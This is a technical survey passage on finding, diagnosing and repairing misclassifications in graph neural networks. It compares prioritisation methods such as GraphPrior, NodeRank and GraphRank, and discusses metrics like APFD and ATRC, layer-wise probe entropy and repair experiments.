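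If a failure disappears after a model is retrained with a repair, the tester should check whether retraining alone would have removed it.

Disagreement between two runs is also a useful sign of error. The first run misclassified about 61% of the products on which the two disagreed, compared with 19% of all products. But the second run gave the same wrong label to two-thirds of the products the first run misclassified, so comparing the runs would miss those errors.

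More training labels reduced disagreement between runs on every graph except PubMed. Stability increased with network width and decreased with depth. Strong weight decay made runs agree more on five of the seven graphs, but Huang and colleagues found that weight decay in the last layer makes underconfidence worse, so a setting that improves stability can harm calibration. These results come from small networks in the transductive setting, without residual connections or normalisation, so the percentages may not apply to larger modern models.

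### Choosing a signal

| Purpose | Signal | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing nodes to label first | Confidence or margin, uncorrected | Confident errors, especially on heterophilic graphs |
| Acting above a confidence threshold | Confidence rescaled with recent labels | Groups whose bias differs from the average; later shifts |
| Including the true label at a set rate | Conformal prediction | New nodes unlike the labelled ones; small groups |
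| Finding predictions that depend on chance | Disagreement between training runs | Errors that every run repeats |

All four signals can miss the same error. Suppose a model in the two-class example learns from nodes with 40 neighbours and a local homophily of 0.75, then has to classify a +1 node with 40 neighbours and a local homophily of 0.25. That node's expected average is −0.46, and the model assigns the node to the wrong class with more than 99.99% confidence. Models from other training runs would learn nearly the same rule and make the same mistake, and a conformal set would probably contain only the wrong label.

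Finding such a node requires information from outside the model. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the graph network's entropy alone did not reveal a failure, but multiplying it by an MLP's entropy did.

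## Finding misclassified nodes with a small labelling budget

Multiplying the two entropies gives each node a single score. A tester can then label the nodes with the highest scores first, which is called test input prioritisation. Suppose a model misclassifies 200 of 1,000 unlabelled nodes and the tester can label only 100. Labelling 100 random nodes would reveal about 20 misclassified ones, while a good ranking might have 60 among its first 100.

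### Measuring a ranking

Let $F$ be the total number of failures and $F_b$ the number among the first $b$ nodes of the ranking. Two measures describe the result at a single budget:

$$\text{PFD} = \frac{F_b}{F}, \qquad \text{TRC} = \frac{F_b}{\min(b, F)}.$$

PFD (percentage of fault detected) is the share of all failures found so far. Despite its name, it counts wrong predictions, not the faults that cause them. TRC (test relative coverage) is the number of failures found divided by the most that the budget could have revealed. In the example, random choice has a PFD of 10% and a TRC of 20%, while the good ranking has a PFD of 30% and a TRC of 60%. Even a perfect ranking would have a PFD of only 50%, because 100 labels can reveal at most 100 of the 200 failures.

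Two other measures summarise many budgets at once. If $o_i$ is the position of the $i$-th failure in a ranking of $n$ nodes, the average percentage of fault detection is

$$\text{APFD} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{F} o_i}{nF} + \frac{1}{2n}.$$

In the example, APFD is 0.9 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 on average for a random one and 0.1 for the worst possible one. Researchers usually rescale APFD to run from 0 to 1. If the worst ranking becomes 0 and the perfect one 1, the rescaled APFD equals the AUROC for error detection.

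ATRC is the average TRC over several budgets, none larger than the number of failures. Yang and colleagues use budgets from 10% to 100% of the number of failures, which would be 20 to 200 labels here. When the budget is small, ATRC is more relevant than APFD, which also depends on parts of the ranking that the tester will never reach.

### Mutants and what it means to kill one

In software engineering, mutation testing checks whether a set of tests is any good. Testers make copies of a program with small deliberate changes, called mutants. A test kills a mutant if the mutant's output differs from the original program's. Dang, Li and colleagues, in *GraphPrior* (2023), use kills to rank nodes:

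1. Retrain the model many times, each time with slightly different settings, such as the width of its layers or the number of passes over the training data.
2. Run the original model and all the mutants on every unlabelled node.
3. For each node and mutant, record a 1 if the mutant's label differs from the original model's (a kill) and a 0 if the labels agree.
4. Rank the nodes by their number of kills, or let a second model turn the pattern of kills into a score.

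A node with many kills has a prediction that depends on details of training, which makes it more likely to be wrong.

The second model, or ranker, is useful because some mutants are better evidence of failure than others. Suppose one mutant disagrees with the original model on 10 nodes, 8 of them failures, and another disagrees on 50 nodes, 10 of them failures. A simple count gives both mutants' disagreements equal weight, although the first mutant's indicate an 80% chance of failure and the second's only 20%. The ranker can learn how much weight to give each mutant from labelled nodes, each marked 1 if the original model misclassifies it and 0 if not. The best ranker in the study was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

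Dang and colleagues tested four architectures on Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed and LastFM, a network of music listeners labelled by home country. They made 80 to 240 mutants for each combination of architecture and dataset and averaged the results over ten training runs. The last four columns give the percentage of all failures found near the top of the ranking.

| Ranking method | APFD | First 10% of nodes | First 20% | First 30% | First 50% |
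|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.500 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Lowest confidence | 0.714 | 26 | 46 | 61 | 82 |
| Most kills | 0.748 | 35 | 59 | 71 | 83 |
| Random forest on kills | 0.766 | 36 | 63 | 76 | 85 |

The mutants helped most at small budgets, an advantage that APFD may not show. For a GCN on LastFM, ranking nodes by kill count and by confidence gave almost the same APFD (0.761 and 0.758), but the first 10% of nodes contained 40% of the failures when ranked by kill count and 30% when ranked by confidence.

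Counting kills was less reliable than the random forest. With the TAGCN architecture on LastFM, it had an APFD of 0.673, below both confidence (0.741) and the random forest (0.779). But the random forest used the labels of the 70% of nodes in the training set, while counting kills needs only the labels required to train the model and its mutants.

On graphs altered by eight attack methods, the advantage over confidence was smaller. The average APFD was 0.711 for confidence, 0.718 for kill counts and 0.732 for the random forest.

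### How much of the signal is chance?

One of GraphPrior's ten mutation rules only changes whether the software stores intermediate results to save time. This shouldn't affect the predictions, so a mutant that differs in nothing else mostly reflects the randomness of a new training run. This raises the question of how much of the benefit of mutants comes from this randomness rather than from the changed settings.

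*Test Input Prioritization for Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2024) presents NodeRank, a method that combines about 144 mutants with two kinds of altered input. NodeRank adds random links to the node in about 265 inputs and increases the node's features by 0.5% to 1.5% in about 147 others. It records a 1 whenever an alteration changes the predicted label, as it does for a kill. NodeRank then trains four rankers on the roughly 556 resulting values for each node and adds up the rankers' scores.

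NodeRank had the highest APFD on all 16 combinations of the same four graphs and four architectures. It averaged 0.783, compared with 0.750 for GraphPrior and 0.707 for the best confidence score. The first 10% of nodes in each ranking contained 33%, 29% and 24% of the failures, respectively. GraphPrior's random forest scored 0.766 in the GraphPrior study, so the size of NodeRank's lead may depend on how the experiment was run.

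The next table shows the average APFD for each set of information Li and colleagues gave the rankers. All rows after the first also include the altered features, and the last three also include the altered links.

| Information given to the rankers | Average APFD |
|---|---|
| Altered features | 0.60 |
| Altered links | 0.66 |
| Copies retrained with unchanged settings | 0.71 |
| Mutants, ignoring disagreements that chance could explain | 0.75 |
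| Mutants, counting every disagreement | 0.78 |

The altered inputs alone did worse than a simple confidence score. Copies with unchanged settings gave a little over a third of the improvement that mutants did. Training randomness is therefore part of the signal, but the changed settings seem to add more.

Filtering out chance disagreements lowered the score. The filter required training the original model and each mutant 20 times, and it counted a kill only if the difference between their outputs was statistically significant and large enough. This suggests that chance disagreement is useful evidence of an error, as it was when Klabunde and Lemmerich compared ordinary training runs. The filter also required about 20 times as much training.

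NodeRank's average APFD was nearly the same, at 0.777, on graphs altered by attacks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of the alterations NodeRank itself uses resemble those attacks, which could favour it in that test.

### How GraphRank ranks nodes

Mutants become expensive on large graphs because each one requires another training run. GraphRank, the method that Yang and colleagues introduced in December 2025, needs no extra copies of the tested model. It collects the following information about each node:

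- the tested model's class probabilities, with their entropy and DeepGini score;
- the entropy of the averaged output from ten runs in which a random half of the values inside the model are set to zero;
- the class probabilities and entropy of an MLP trained separately on the labelled nodes' features;
- the node's degree, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

With $C$ classes, this makes $2C+5$ numbers per node. GraphRank then averages each number over the node and its neighbours, and keeps both the original and the average. So the ranker receives $4C+10$ numbers per node, which is 38 for Cora and 198 for ogbn-products. Keeping the original numbers matters for misclassified nodes whose neighbours are classified correctly, since averaging could make those nodes look correctly classified too.

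The MLP gives a second prediction for each node that doesn't depend on the links. Yang and colleagues plotted each signal separately and found that low entropy in the tested model was a good sign of a correct prediction, but high entropy was a less reliable sign of a failure. High entropy in the MLP identified failures better, though it also flagged many nodes that the tested model had classified correctly. Failures were also more common among nodes with few links. A ranker that combines these signals can rely on each one where it works best.

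The ranker is XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. With a budget of 100 labels, the procedure is:

1. Train the ranker on labelled validation nodes, marking each as a failure or a correct prediction.
2. Rank the unlabelled nodes and label the top ten.
3. Add those ten nodes to the ranker's training data and retrain it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until ten rounds have used up the budget.

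This retrains only the ranker, not the tested model. The validation nodes need to be separate from the tested model's training nodes. If the model is right on 98% of its training nodes but 80% of new ones, a ranker trained on those training nodes would have two failures per hundred nodes to learn from instead of 20, and those failures might not be typical. GraphPrior and NodeRank train their rankers on the training part of the graph, so this problem could affect both.

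### Results on large graphs

Yang and colleagues tested four architectures on ogbn-products, Reddit (posts from 41 communities) and Flickr (images in seven classes). The models correctly classified about 76% of the test nodes on ogbn-products, 95% on Reddit and 51% on Flickr. GraphRank had the highest ATRC in 11 of the 12 combinations of architecture and dataset. The exception was the SIGN architecture on Reddit, where GraphRank scored 62.6%, behind GraphPrior at 69.2% and DeepGini at 63.7%.

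These budgets were large in absolute terms. The usual split of ogbn-products has about 2.2 million test products, and the EnGCN model misclassified about a quarter of them. The smallest budget included in the average was a tenth of the misclassified products, or about 55,000 labels.

Averaging the published scores over the 12 cases shows where GraphRank's advantage comes from.

| Method | Average ATRC, % |
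|---|---|
| Random | 25.9 |
| Margin | 62.4 |
| GraphPrior, six mutants | 64.1 |
| NodeRank, six mutants | 66.1 |
| GraphRank, tested model's outputs only | 61.5 |
| GraphRank, with MLP and degree | 62.9 |
| GraphRank, with neighbour averages | 63.7 |
| GraphRank, with ten labelling rounds | 69.1 |

Without the ten rounds of feedback, GraphRank beat margin, which needs no training, by only 1.3 points, and it beat NodeRank in just 3 of the 12 cases. The feedback added 5.4 points. GraphPrior and NodeRank did not receive it in this comparison, although their rankers could use it too.

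GraphPrior and NodeRank also had only six mutants each, because Yang and colleagues lacked the computing resources to run more on graphs of this size. In the original studies, GraphPrior used at least 80 and NodeRank about 144, along with its altered inputs. The limit is understandable given the running times. For EnGCN on ogbn-products, GraphPrior took 5,487 seconds and NodeRank 5,819, compared with 1,643 for GraphRank. If nearly all of GraphPrior's time went into its six mutants, 80 would take about 20 hours. On Reddit, GraphRank took 136 seconds and the other two over 3,300 each.

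Mutants may still contain information that GraphRank lacks. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the tested model's outputs with signals from mutants and kept the rest of GraphRank unchanged. The reported gains imply an average ATRC of about 69.6% with GraphPrior's signals and 71.5% with NodeRank's, the latter 2.4 points higher than GraphRank's own result. A tester who can generate a few mutants might therefore do best by combining them with repeated labelling.

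GraphRank's advantages over GraphPrior (reported p = 0.069) and NodeRank (reported p = 0.40) are not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. But the test ignored which scores came from the same graph and model, so differences between graphs can hide a consistent difference between methods. Comparing all 12 GraphRank averages with all 12 NodeRank averages, regardless of the graph, reproduces the p-value of 0.40.

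When compared on the same graph and model, GraphRank beat each rival in 11 of 12 cases. If two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur only 0.6% of the time, assuming the cases were independent, but these 12 come from only three graphs. GraphRank's lead over these versions of its rivals is still probably real, but the comparison doesn't show that it would beat them if they used more mutants or received the same feedback.

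GraphRank helped less with fewer rounds. On ogbn-products, it scored 77.0% for EnGCN and 75.7% for SIGN with three rounds, compared with 82.6% and 81.5% with ten. The three-round result for SIGN was below the 77.7% of NNS, an older method that averages a node's class probabilities with those of similar nodes. Without repeated rounds, replacing the XGBoost ranker with a small neural network lowered the average ATRC to 54.9%, well below margin.

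### Small and heterophilic graphs

GraphRank had the highest ATRC in all nine tests, which covered three architectures on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. In six of the nine, its lead over the next-best method was about a point or less. With GAT on Cora, for example, it scored 57.0% and margin scored 56.1%. That test set had about 812 papers, roughly 215 of them misclassified, so at the largest budget a difference of 0.9 points is about two papers. The largest lead was 4.9 points, for a GCN on PubMed.

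The table gives the ATRC on two heterophilic graphs. Dir-GNN is an architecture designed for heterophily.

| Graph | Tested model | GraphRank, % | Best other method, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman-empire | GAT | 90.6 | 74.2 |
| Roman-empire | Dir-GNN | 87.1 | 72.2 |
| Amazon-ratings | GAT | 69.4 | 68.1 |
| Amazon-ratings | Dir-GNN | 69.1 | 67.6 |

The MLP may explain GraphRank's large gains on Roman-empire, where Luan and colleagues found an MLP more accurate than a plain GCN. Yang and colleagues didn't test GraphRank without the MLP on this graph, so the repeated rounds could also be responsible.

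The Amazon-ratings scores are less impressive than they look. A random ranking's expected TRC equals the model's error rate if the budget doesn't exceed the number of failures. The best of Platonov and colleagues' 17 models misclassified about 46% of these products. If the models behind the TRC scores were no better, a random ranking would score at least about 46% on average.

### Failures among neighbours

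Yang and colleagues also found that misclassified nodes tended to have a larger share of misclassified neighbours than correctly classified nodes did, although some misclassified nodes had few or none. The researchers attribute this to homophily, but message passing could produce the same pattern.

A tester could use this clustering to choose which nodes to label. Suppose every node has the same degree, 20% of all nodes are failures, and 40% of a failure's neighbours are also failures. Labelling a random neighbour of a known failure would reveal another failure 40% of the time, twice the rate for random nodes. Among the neighbours of a correctly classified node, the rate would be 15%.

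GraphRank uses this pattern only indirectly. It averages the neighbours' probabilities, entropies and degrees, but not the results of labelling them. The ranker learns from each new failure what failures look like, but it doesn't specifically raise the scores of the nodes next to that failure. A natural extension would be to add the share of each node's labelled neighbours that turned out to be failures, though this would help only where the tester has already labelled some neighbours.

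### The cost of the validation set

The example budget of 100 labels excludes the validation labels that GraphRank needs before the first round. Developers often already have a labelled validation set. If they don't, those labels should count toward the budget, and margin or a kill count may be the better choice.

The validation set must also contain enough failures to learn from. A model with 95% accuracy would misclassify about 50 of 1,000 validation nodes, and a model with 99% accuracy about ten. Li and colleagues raise the same problem for NodeRank. Having too few failures could be one reason for GraphRank's weaker results on Reddit. Yang and colleagues offer another reason, which is that an accurate model's own outputs are already good signals, so the MLP adds little.

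A distribution shift between validation and test nodes can also mislead the ranker. In the usual split of ogbn-products, the validation products sell better than the test products. Labels from the early rounds would help correct this, because they come from the test products. The scores are consistent with that explanation, since the ten rounds added 8.5 points on ogbn-products and just under four on each of the other graphs.

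### Many failures, few causes

Sixty failures may be less informative than they sound if 50 of them have the same cause. One false pattern can affect a whole group of connected nodes, as when a GCN wrongly labelled the active neighbours of inactive users in the Questions dataset. Repeated rounds could narrow the selection further, because a ranker trained on several failures of one kind will tend to give similar nodes high scores and leave failures of another kind near the bottom.

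PFD, APFD, TRC and ATRC can't detect this problem because they count each wrong prediction equally. None of the three studies measured how many distinct causes its selected failures represented. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues group similar failures on images and count the groups, and their approach could be adapted to nodes by using node features and neighbourhoods. A tester could also limit how many labels go to one class or one part of the graph. Either change would probably reveal fewer failures in total but more kinds of failure.

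### Keeping an honest estimate of accuracy

Labelling likely failures also makes the model look less accurate than it is. In the original example, the 100 labels would suggest an accuracy of 40% instead of 80%, and a better ranking would increase this bias. Li and colleagues therefore treat finding failures and estimating accuracy as separate tasks with separate methods.

A tester who needs both can divide the budget. One option is to label the top 50 nodes, then label 50 chosen at random from the other 950. If 30 of the top 50 are failures and nine of the random 50 are, the estimated total is

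$$30 + 950 \times \frac{9}{50} = 201,$$

which gives an accuracy of 79.9%. The next table compares this plan with using all 100 labels in one way, assuming that 60% of the nodes at the top of the ranking are failures.

| Use of 100 labels | Failures found, on average | Typical error in estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All random | 20 | 4.0 points |
| Top 50, then 50 random from the rest | 39 | 5.1 points |
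| Top 100 | 60 | no reliable estimate |

The mixed plan finds nearly twice as many failures as random choice and loses only about a point of precision. Its random half can also reveal confident errors that every signal in the ranking misses.

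## Diagnosing the cause of a failure and repairing the model

A tester who has labelled 100 nodes and found 60 failures knows which of those nodes the model gets wrong, but not how to fix the model. Even in the five-paper graph, there are several ways to correct the error on paper D. Deleting D's link to A corrects it, and so does giving more weight to D's own text. Raising the cut-off between the two subjects from 0 to 0.3 also corrects D, but then the model misclassifies A, which scores 0.21.

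The right repair depends on where the useful information went missing.

| Where the problem lies | Repair that could work |
|---|---|
| The features and links never contained the answer | Collect better data |
| The layers destroyed the information | Change the layers or their number |
| The representation still has the information, but the classifier misuses it | Fit a new classifier |
| The reference label is wrong | Correct the label |

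### Probing a frozen representation

A probe is a new classifier that a tester fits on a trained model's frozen representation. Because the representation doesn't change, any improvement must come from using it better.

In the two-class example, a +1 node and a −1 node could both have an average of −0.6, and no probe on that average can separate them. If the model also keeps each node's own feature, a probe can use it to classify both nodes correctly, even if the original classifier relied on the average.

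A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, as Ness and colleagues note about their retraining tests. Suppose the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) belong to one class, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) to the other. The two coordinates determine the class, but no straight line separates the classes, so a linear probe gets at most three of the four points right.

A linear probe's success counts only on nodes held out from fitting, because with 512 numbers per node, the probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, on up to 513 nodes.

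### Entropy at each layer

Bao and colleagues use the labelled training nodes to fit one linear probe to the input features and one to the output of each layer. They then measure how evenly each probe spreads probability over the $C$ classes.

Their measure, normalised entropy, is the ordinary entropy divided by $\log C$, its largest possible value. It is 0 if one class has all the probability and 1 if every class has the same share. Probabilities of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10 give 0.58, while 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20 give 0.96. If average entropy falls from one layer to the next, the labels have usually become easier to read from the representation.

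They trained four-layer GCNs and GATs on 12 datasets, with five runs of each, and used versions of squirrel and chameleon without the duplicate pages. For each of the 24 combinations, they compared the change in probe accuracy between the input and the last layer with the change in four other measures:

- the normalised entropy of the probes;
- Dirichlet energy, corrected for the size of the representations;
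- the average angular distance between all pairs of nodes;
- the group distance ratio, which divides the distance between classes by the distance within them.

| Measure | Correlation with change in accuracy | 95% interval | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe entropy | −0.67 | −0.86 to −0.34 | −0.71 |
| Dirichlet energy | −0.07 | −0.41 to 0.19 | −0.27 |
| Average distance | 0.01 | −0.49 to 0.70 | 0.17 |
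| Group distance ratio | 0.34 | −0.09 to 0.72 | 0.62 |

Entropy was clearly the best guide to whether message passing had helped. The comparison favours entropy, though, because it and accuracy come from the same probes, while the other measures don't involve a classifier. A correlation of −0.67 also leaves more than half of the variation in accuracy unexplained. Bao and colleagues didn't include the rank measures that Zhang and colleagues had found to track accuracy in deep networks, because rank depends on layer width, which varies in the networks Bao and colleagues tested.

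Entropy is useful in practice because, once the probes exist, a tester can compute it for any node without knowing the node's label. If enough labelled nodes are available, probe accuracy is a more direct measure.

### Telling heterophily from excess depth

Heterophily and excess depth can both lower accuracy, but they need different repairs. Removing layers won't help if the first round of averaging already does harm. To tell the two causes apart, Bao and colleagues train a shallow model and a deep one and look at the entropy after the first layer of each.

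The tests used synthetic graphs with 500 nodes and ten classes, and graph neural networks at eight depths from 2 to 20 layers. In the heterophilic graphs, 11% of links joined nodes of the same class, compared with 86.5% in the homophilic graphs.

| Graph | Shallow model, first layer | Deep model, first layer |
|---|---|---|
| Heterophilic | Entropy rises | Entropy rises |
| Homophilic | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |

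The pattern in the heterophilic row held in all 80 runs, across both architectures and every depth. On the homophilic graphs, entropy fell in all 20 runs with two or four layers and rose in deeper models, which also had lower final accuracy. Cora and Roman-empire showed the same two patterns. Testing only the deep model isn't enough to identify the cause, since its entropy rises in either case.

Bao and colleagues interpret the homophilic pattern as oversmoothing, but the damage in the first layer looks more like ordinary training difficulty. After one layer, a ten-layer network has averaged only once, just like a four-layer network on the same graph, so only the learned weights differ. Repeated averaging may do further harm in later layers.

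Comparison with an MLP of the same depths and widths would help separate the two and also test the heterophilic pattern. The hidden layers have only 32 numbers per node, while Roman-empire has 300 input features, so compression could cause part of the early rise in entropy on that dataset.

### Why the signal weakens for single nodes

Entropy depends on how concentrated the probabilities are, not on whether the favoured class is right. Suppose a probe gives these probabilities to the true class of each of two nodes in a two-class graph.

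| Layer | Node 1, true class | Node 1, entropy | Node 2, true class | Node 2, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.47 |

The entropies are identical, although the model becomes confidently right about node 1 and confidently wrong about node 2. The model can easily become confidently wrong about a node with many neighbours from another class.

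On the synthetic graphs, Bao and colleagues correlated each node's entropy across the layers with how little probability the model gave its true class. For four-layer models, the average correlation was about 0.5 on the homophilic graphs. On the heterophilic graphs it was −0.10 for GCN and −0.27 for GAT, so falling entropy was, if anything, weakly associated with a lower probability for the true class. The method is therefore better suited to diagnosing a model on a whole graph than to explaining a single failure from a tester's list.

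### Could different weights have corrected the error?

A tester can examine the last round of message passing for a single node. Tomeh and Attali (2026), in *Local Evidence and Geometric Readout Repair in Trained GNNs*, keep every message fixed and look for new weights that would make the model predict the true class. The weights can't be negative, and their total must stay the same.

Let $\ell_{a,c}$ be what message $a$ adds to the score of class $c$ per unit of weight, $\beta_c$ the part of the score that stays fixed, and $m$ the original total weight. In the simplest case, the check computes

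$$\gamma(c) = \max_{\lambda \ge 0,\ \sum_a \lambda_a = m}\ \min_{r \neq c}\left[\beta_c - \beta_r + \sum_a \lambda_a\,(\ell_{a,c} - \ell_{a,r})\right].$$

The inner part is the lead of class $c$ over its strongest rival. If $\gamma(c)$ is positive, some choice of weights makes class $c$ win. Finding the best weights is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly.

For paper D, the weights are 0.33 on its own feature of −1, 0.29 on A's feature of 2 and 0.41 on E's feature of 0. Moving all the weight to D's own feature gives a score of −1.03, which predicts the correct subject. If D's own feature were 1 instead, the three messages would be 1, 2 and 0, and no weights could produce a negative score, so the repair would have to change the messages.

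Tomeh and Attali ran the check on eight datasets with eight architectures and ten splits. On average, new weights could have corrected 59.2% of the errors. The share ranged from 39.9% for GraphSAGE to 88.3% for SGC, which collects features from two links away in a single step.

That is weaker evidence of usable information than it seems, because a single message favouring the true class is often enough. If each message favours one of five classes at random, a node with three messages has a 49% chance of receiving at least one that favours the true class, and a node with 20 has a 99% chance. The number of messages does seem to affect the results. For the GCN, the check could correct 20% of errors on CiteSeer, where nodes receive about four messages each, and 89% on squirrel, where they receive about 77 (this version of squirrel still has the duplicate pages). Other factors must matter too,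 since the check could correct 54% of errors on Roman-empire, where nodes also receive about four messages each. A useful control would be to count how often new weights could make a randomly chosen wrong class win.

The check also can't serve as a repair, because the tester has to specify the target class. For paper D, putting all the weight on A's message gives 2.06 and the label "machine learning", so the weights can be set to produce either subject, and the tester needs the true label to know which set is right.

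### Repairs that work without the true label

A practical repair has to choose its correction using only the features, links and model outputs. Tomeh and Attali froze each trained network and used the training labels to fit small add-on networks. One predicts new weights for a node's messages. Another keeps the existing weights and adds a correction to the class scores, which allows predictions that no reweighting could produce. They also tested two simpler repairs that don't use the set of messages.

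| Repair | Uses the set of messages? | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62.6 |
| New linear classifier | No | 62.1 |
| New message weights | Yes | 63.8 |
| Correction to the scores | No | 64.6 |
| Correction to the scores | Yes | 65.3 |

Predicting new weights raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. The original models misclassified 37.4% of nodes, so this removed about 3% of their errors, far less than the 59.2% that could be corrected when the correct label was known. Correcting the scores worked better, and most of that gain didn't require the messages.

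Tomeh and Attali's new linear classifier lowered accuracy slightly, while Ness and colleagues got gains from retraining the last layer. These results are compatible because Ness and colleagues gave extra weight to groups the model fitted badly and measured the gain on heterophilic or other unusual nodes. Tomeh and Attali used ordinary training and measured accuracy on all nodes, so their new classifier was unlikely to differ much from the old one.

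On Roman-empire, a failed probe also could have misled a tester into thinking that the GCN had lost information it still held. A new linear classifier lowered the GCN's accuracy from 53.8% to 51.8%, but a non-linear correction based only on the node's frozen representation and original scores raised it to 68.1%. Adding the messages raised it to 76.3%.

This one graph accounts for about 60% of the average gain from the best repair. The gains on Cora and CiteSeer were close to zero. Even on Roman-empire, the repaired GCN was less accurate than an unrepaired GraphSAGE, at 79.2%, and GraphSAGE gained nothing from the repair. Much of the benefit may come from restoring a node's own information, which GraphSAGE already keeps in a separate term as well as in the average. A developer who can retrain the model would do better to change the architecture.

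### Similar nodes with different predictions

Comparing nodes can also reveal errors. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Counterfactual Evidences for Node Classification*, search for pairs of nodes that have similar features and neighbourhoods but different predicted labels. They call such a pair counterfactual evidence. In a graph of bank customers, for example, a pair could be two similar customers, one whose loan the model approved and one whose loan it refused. Both nodes in a pair already exist, whereas a counterfactual explanation alters one node's surroundings until its prediction changes, and the altered version may be impossible in practice.

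To measure similarity, Qiu and colleagues repeatedly update each node's features $x_v$:

$$x_v^{(l+1)} = \alpha\,x_v^{(l)} + \frac{1-\alpha}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u \in N(v)} \cos\!\left(x_v^{(l)}, x_u^{(l)}\right) x_u^{(l)}.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much a node keeps of its own features, and the cosine gives less weight to neighbours unlike the node. The method, which needs no labels, then adds up each node's vectors from all rounds and compares two nodes by the cosine between their totals.

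With two classes, if both nodes in a pair have the same true label, the model has misclassified exactly one of them. On Cora and PubMed, the GCN's accuracy was well below average among the most similar pairs, and it rose towards the overall figure as less similar pairs were added. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the most similar pairs consist mainly of borderline nodes.

The pairs might also expose some confident errors. In the two-class example without noise, a −1 neighbour of a +1 node has a cosine of −1, so the update adds $(-1)\times(-1) = 1$, the same as for a +1 neighbour. Every +1 node therefore keeps the feature 1, whatever its local homophily. A heterophilic node that the GCN confidently misclassifies would then perfectly match a homophilic node of its class that the GCN gets right. The effect would be weaker on citation networks because word-count features are never negative, but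 dissimilar neighbours would still have less weight than in a GCN. The model's confidence in its errors among the top pairs would show whether this happens.

Pairs of similar nodes with opposite predictions can also suggest a cause. For each defendant in a graph of bail decisions, Qiu and colleagues took the ten most similar defendants with the opposite prediction and counted how many lacked a given feature value. For a GCN, "white" had the highest score, at 0.55. For FairGNN, a model designed to reduce bias, "white" scored 0.48 and ranked sixth. These scores need a baseline, because defendants matched at random would also often differ in race.

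Finally, they fine-tuned a GCN on labelled pairs from PubMed (1,200 in one experiment), and its accuracy improved on the remaining test nodes. They didn't compare this with fine-tuning on the same number of random nodes, so the extra labels alone could explain the improvement.

### Retraining on discovered failures

The simplest way to use a list of failures is to add the newly labelled nodes to the training set and retrain the model. Yang and colleagues tried this with nodes chosen from the test set, numbering up to one-fifth of the training set, and measured the change in accuracy on validation nodes. The table shows this change in percentage points, averaged over four architectures.

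| How the nodes were chosen | ogbn-products | Reddit | Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Margin | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| NodeRank | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| GraphRank | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.85 |

GraphRank, which learns to recognise failures from labelled nodes, gained between 0.23 and 1.10 points across the 12 individual cases, while choosing nodes at random gave results from a loss of 0.07 to a gain of 0.27. The choice of nodes clearly mattered, but the gains were small. On ogbn-products, the models misclassified about 24% of the test products, so a gain of half a point corrects roughly 2% of the errors.

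GraphRank's lead over the other methods may also be overstated. Its ranker learns from the labels of validation nodes. If the improvement was then measured on those same nodes, GraphRank had an advantage over random choice and margin, because it could choose training nodes that resembled the failures on which it would be scored.

Dang and colleagues found that careful selection had only a slight advantage over random choice on smaller graphs. One possible reason is that their models started with low accuracy, between 35% and 70%. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019) reports that for image models, retraining on prioritised inputs usually beat retraining on random ones, but random inputs worked better for models with low accuracy. A weak model may benefit more from typical examples than from difficult ones. The Flickr results don't fit this explanation, though, because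 the Flickr models were right only about half the time and still gained the most from careful selection.

More labels can't separate two nodes that share a representation unless retraining also changes what information the layers preserve. If the representation does contain each node's own feature, the labels could train the classifier to use it. It is therefore worth probing the model for this feature before paying for a large batch of labels.

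In the transductive setting, replacing wrong predictions with the correct labels may fix more errors than retraining on those labels. The budget on ogbn-products was about 39,000 labels. If 77% of the products GraphRank selected were failures, as its average score on that graph suggests, using their correct labels would fix about 30,000 predictions, or 1.4% of the test set. That is more than twice the gain from retraining, although only retraining can help with unlabelled products.
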